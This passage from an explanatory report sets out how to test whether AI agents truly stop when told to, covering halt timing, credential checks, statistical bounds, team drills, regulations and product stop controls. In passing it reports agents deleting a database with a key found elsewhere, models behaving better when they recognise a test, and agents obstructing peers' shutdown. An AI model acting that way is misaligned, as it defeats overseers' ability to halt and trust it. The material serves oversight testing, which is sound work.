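Testers should measure the time to halt from the manager's request to the last change in any outside system, using that system's own log. The agent's message that it has stopped is not evidence that the changes have ended. The slowest trials matter more than the average. If an agent halts within 1 second in 48 trials and takes 15 seconds in two others, the average is about 1.6 seconds, but each slow trial leaves enough time for a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

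The tester should count the actions the agent takes after the stop request and separate those on the approved abort plan from all others. The type of action matters as well as the number, since a single deletion fails the trial but counting records ten more times does no harm.

The tester compares the state the agent leaves behind with the safe state the company has chosen for that stage. For the database move, the tester checks which database each application uses, which passwords still work and how many records each database holds. A customer should also be able to make a booking.

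The company measures the rate of false aborts on the sound runs with no stop request. If the agent halts in 4 out of 100 such runs, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 9%.

### Confirming that everything has ended

Tsipursky describes a drill for broadband companies that can be adapted for the database move. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and an unsent notification to a vendor. Halfway through, the company withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened.

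After the halt, the tester can try each of the agent's credentials and confirm that the service refuses it. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* quotes Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket, who recommends giving each agent a separate key so that the company can tell which agent is responsible for any further activity. The company can also revoke that key without cutting off the other agents. But an agent may find a key elsewhere, as the PocketOS agent did, and revoking the run's own keys doesn't disable that one. To check for this, the tester can leave a decoy key in an unrelated file and watch for any use of it.

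The tester should compare the harness's register of sub-agents and background jobs with the cloud provider's list of running machines and scheduled jobs, because the register may be incomplete. A nightly copying job won't show up in a check five minutes after the halt, so the tester has to wait a day or move the test system's clock forward.

The tester should also restart the agent. OpenClaw keeps a memory between sessions, and IMDA warns that a malicious instruction stored there can survive a restart. An accurate note such as "migration unfinished" might also prompt the agent to resume the task. IMDA advises rebuilding the agent's environment from a clean image if there are signs of compromise.

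Stopping the agent's own processes may not be enough. According to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in August 2026 that emergency controls may also need to restrict network access and cut the link between agents and the computers running their models. Each of these controls needs to be tested separately so that any failure is found before an emergency.

### What a clean result shows

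Suppose an agent passes every trial. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
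| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

An agent that fails to stop on an average of one request in 200 still has a 22% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and the tester would need about 470 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. If the company fixes the fault and tests a new version, the tester has to start the count again.

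The bound for the whole test doesn't apply to individual stages. If the company spreads 300 trials evenly over six stages, only 50 test a stop just before the deletion, so the bound there is 5.8%. That stop matters most, so it should get the most trials.

Running 30,000 trials is possible for software, although making them informative is harder. At ten minutes each, the trials would take 5,000 hours, or about two days on 100 copies of the test system.

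#### Trials that are not independent

Suppose the 300 trials consist of ten test databases with 30 repeats each. If an agent either always stops or never stops with a given database, the company has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is 26%. For cases in between, a common approximation divides the number of trials by

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of repeats per database and $\rho$ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Even with $\rho = 0.1$, the 300 trials are worth only about 77, and the bound is 3.8%. A clean result gives the tester no way to estimate $\rho$, because there are no failures to show whether they cluster.

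Running 300 different trials is therefore better than repeating ten. Some repetition is still useful. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends both varied test data and repeated runs, since an agent may respond differently to the same input.

#### Unusual conditions

The bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. Suppose the cloud provider's interface freezes in 1 run out of 500, and every stop attempted during a freeze fails. Then 300 ordinary trials have a 55% chance of never including a freeze. Even a perfectly representative sample of ordinary runs would show a failure rate of only 0.2%.

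Stop requests could fail much more often in actual use, because people tend to ask for a stop when something is already wrong. If one real stop request in ten comes during a freeze, at least 10% of requests will fail. The tester should therefore deliberately create freezes, lost network connections and failures of the approval service, and report those results separately. IMDA recommends that the system deny actions by default when the approval service fails.

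#### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. This risk is realistic, because the benchmark transcripts in Biyani and colleagues' experiments looked like tests to other models. Bengio and colleagues list evaluations that still work when a model recognises them as a research priority.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of the 300 trials as tests and always stops in those. Only the other 30 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the real upper bound on its failure rate is 9.5%. The tester doesn't know which 30 they are. If the model recognises every trial, running 30,000 more of the same kind won't help.

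One remedy is to interrupt a random sample of real runs at points where a pause does little harm, such as during copying or just before the deletion. The model then has far fewer clues to tell the test from an ordinary stop. The scripted test of the harness doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to rely on the harness for the stops that matter most.

Multiplying a 1% bound on the model's failure rate by a 1% bound on the harness's gives a valid bound of 1 in 10,000 only if the two fail independently. They might not, because a frozen server could prevent both the model from reading the stop request and the harness from acting on it.

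Test results also go out of date. IMDA lists model updates and changes to tools among the events that should prompt a new review. After a model update, the company would have to repeat the trials of the agent's behaviour, but the results of trials on an unchanged harness would still mostly hold.

### The stand-down drill

In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argued that organisations should give agents no access to their systems until they are sure that the agents will obey an order to stop. It proposed a stand-down drill, in which the organisation tells an agent to stand down, then checks that it can no longer reach any systems and that it is no longer doing anything. Both checks are necessary because an idle agent may still hold a working key, and a job the agent started may keep running on another machine after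 the agent has lost its keys.

According to the article, the drill must take place while agents are working as a team. Tests of single agents can easily miss behaviour like the joint attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

Teams also create failures that don't exist for one agent. If each of 20 agents independently fails to stop 1% of the time, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them keeps going. The likely failures depend on how the team is organised. IMDA describes three simple designs:

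- In a sequential team, each agent passes its output to the next. If the company stops the agent that checks the copy, the next one may treat the partial results as complete and delete the original.
- In a supervised team, one agent gives tasks to the others. It may mistake a stopped agent for a crashed one and start a replacement.
- In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. Another agent may pick up the deletion because it looks unfinished.

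A drill for a team of agents should stop one worker, then the supervisor, then the whole team, with a fresh run each time. After each stop, the tester should check whether the named agent has stopped and whether the work has ended too. In experiments, some agents have obstructed the shutdown of their peers, so the drill should also include agents that have worked together for a while.

The proposed checks don't cover the state left behind, so the drill needs a third one for that.

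One successful drill provides almost no evidence about rare failures, since the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is still 95%. A single drill can still find faults that occur every time, such as a key that nobody remembered to revoke.

### What governments ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. Bengio and colleagues note that this includes being able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button and to disregard, override or reverse its output. The article also accepts a procedure similar to a stop button, but the system must halt in a safe state. Cutting off the database agent's tool calls just after step 7 would be unlikely to meet this requirement.

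The article covers only high-risk systems, so it probably wouldn't apply to an ordinary company moving its customer database. It isn't yet in force for high-risk systems either. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed their duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The OpenClaw guide from Singapore's IMDA recommends putting kill switches, limits on outgoing connections and logging on a separate control plane, a layer of infrastructure that the agent cannot access or modify. The recommendation is not legally binding. A company can test whether its own setup follows it by having an agent or a script try to change each control.

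China released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. The government drafted it with research organisations and leading companies, according to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025). The framework mentions "circuit breakers" and "one-click control". Bengio and colleagues write that it mandates them, while Carnegie Endowment (2025) writes that it suggests them for extreme situations. "Suggests" is probably more accurate, since Lin presents the framework as a guideline.

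An abort rule that the agent applies to itself would satisfy little of this:

| Requirement | Does the agent's own abort rule satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| EU: a person can bring the system to a safe halt | No. It may help the agent to halt safely, but it gives nobody a way to stop a plan that passes |
| Singapore: stop controls run separately from the agent | No. The agent applies the rule, so it can misapply or lose it |
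| China: circuit breakers | Perhaps, if the rule halts the run automatically and the agent can't override it |
| China: one-click control | No. The control has to respond to a person |

An abort rule is more like a circuit breaker, which trips automatically when the current exceeds a limit, than a stop button, which someone has to press. But the rule is unreliable if the agent can talk itself out of following it. Moving the rule into the harness would solve that problem and bring it closer to Singapore's guidance. The company would still need a separate control that lets people stop the agent.

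Other proposals concern whole models. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026 that would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. Neither this bill nor the related ones in the article had become law by early October. The UK government rejected a kill-switch amendment to a cybersecurity bill, arguing that Britain can't simply turn AI off. A national switch would also be a poor way to stop a single task, such as a database migration.

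### Stop controls in existing products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four agents that act autonomously had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene between the initial request and the end of the task.

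Some business platforms could only stop all of a customer's agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Such a control might formally meet a requirement for a stop button, but a manager who has to interrupt every colleague's work to prevent one deletion will probably hesitate. A drill on one of these platforms should therefore measure how long staff take to decide as well as how long the software takes to halt.

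Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents' behaviour, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on their entries. A documented stop button may therefore not work, and some products with no documented button may still have a stop control. The index describes products as they were on 31 December 2025, so a company choosing an agent now would have to check the current version.
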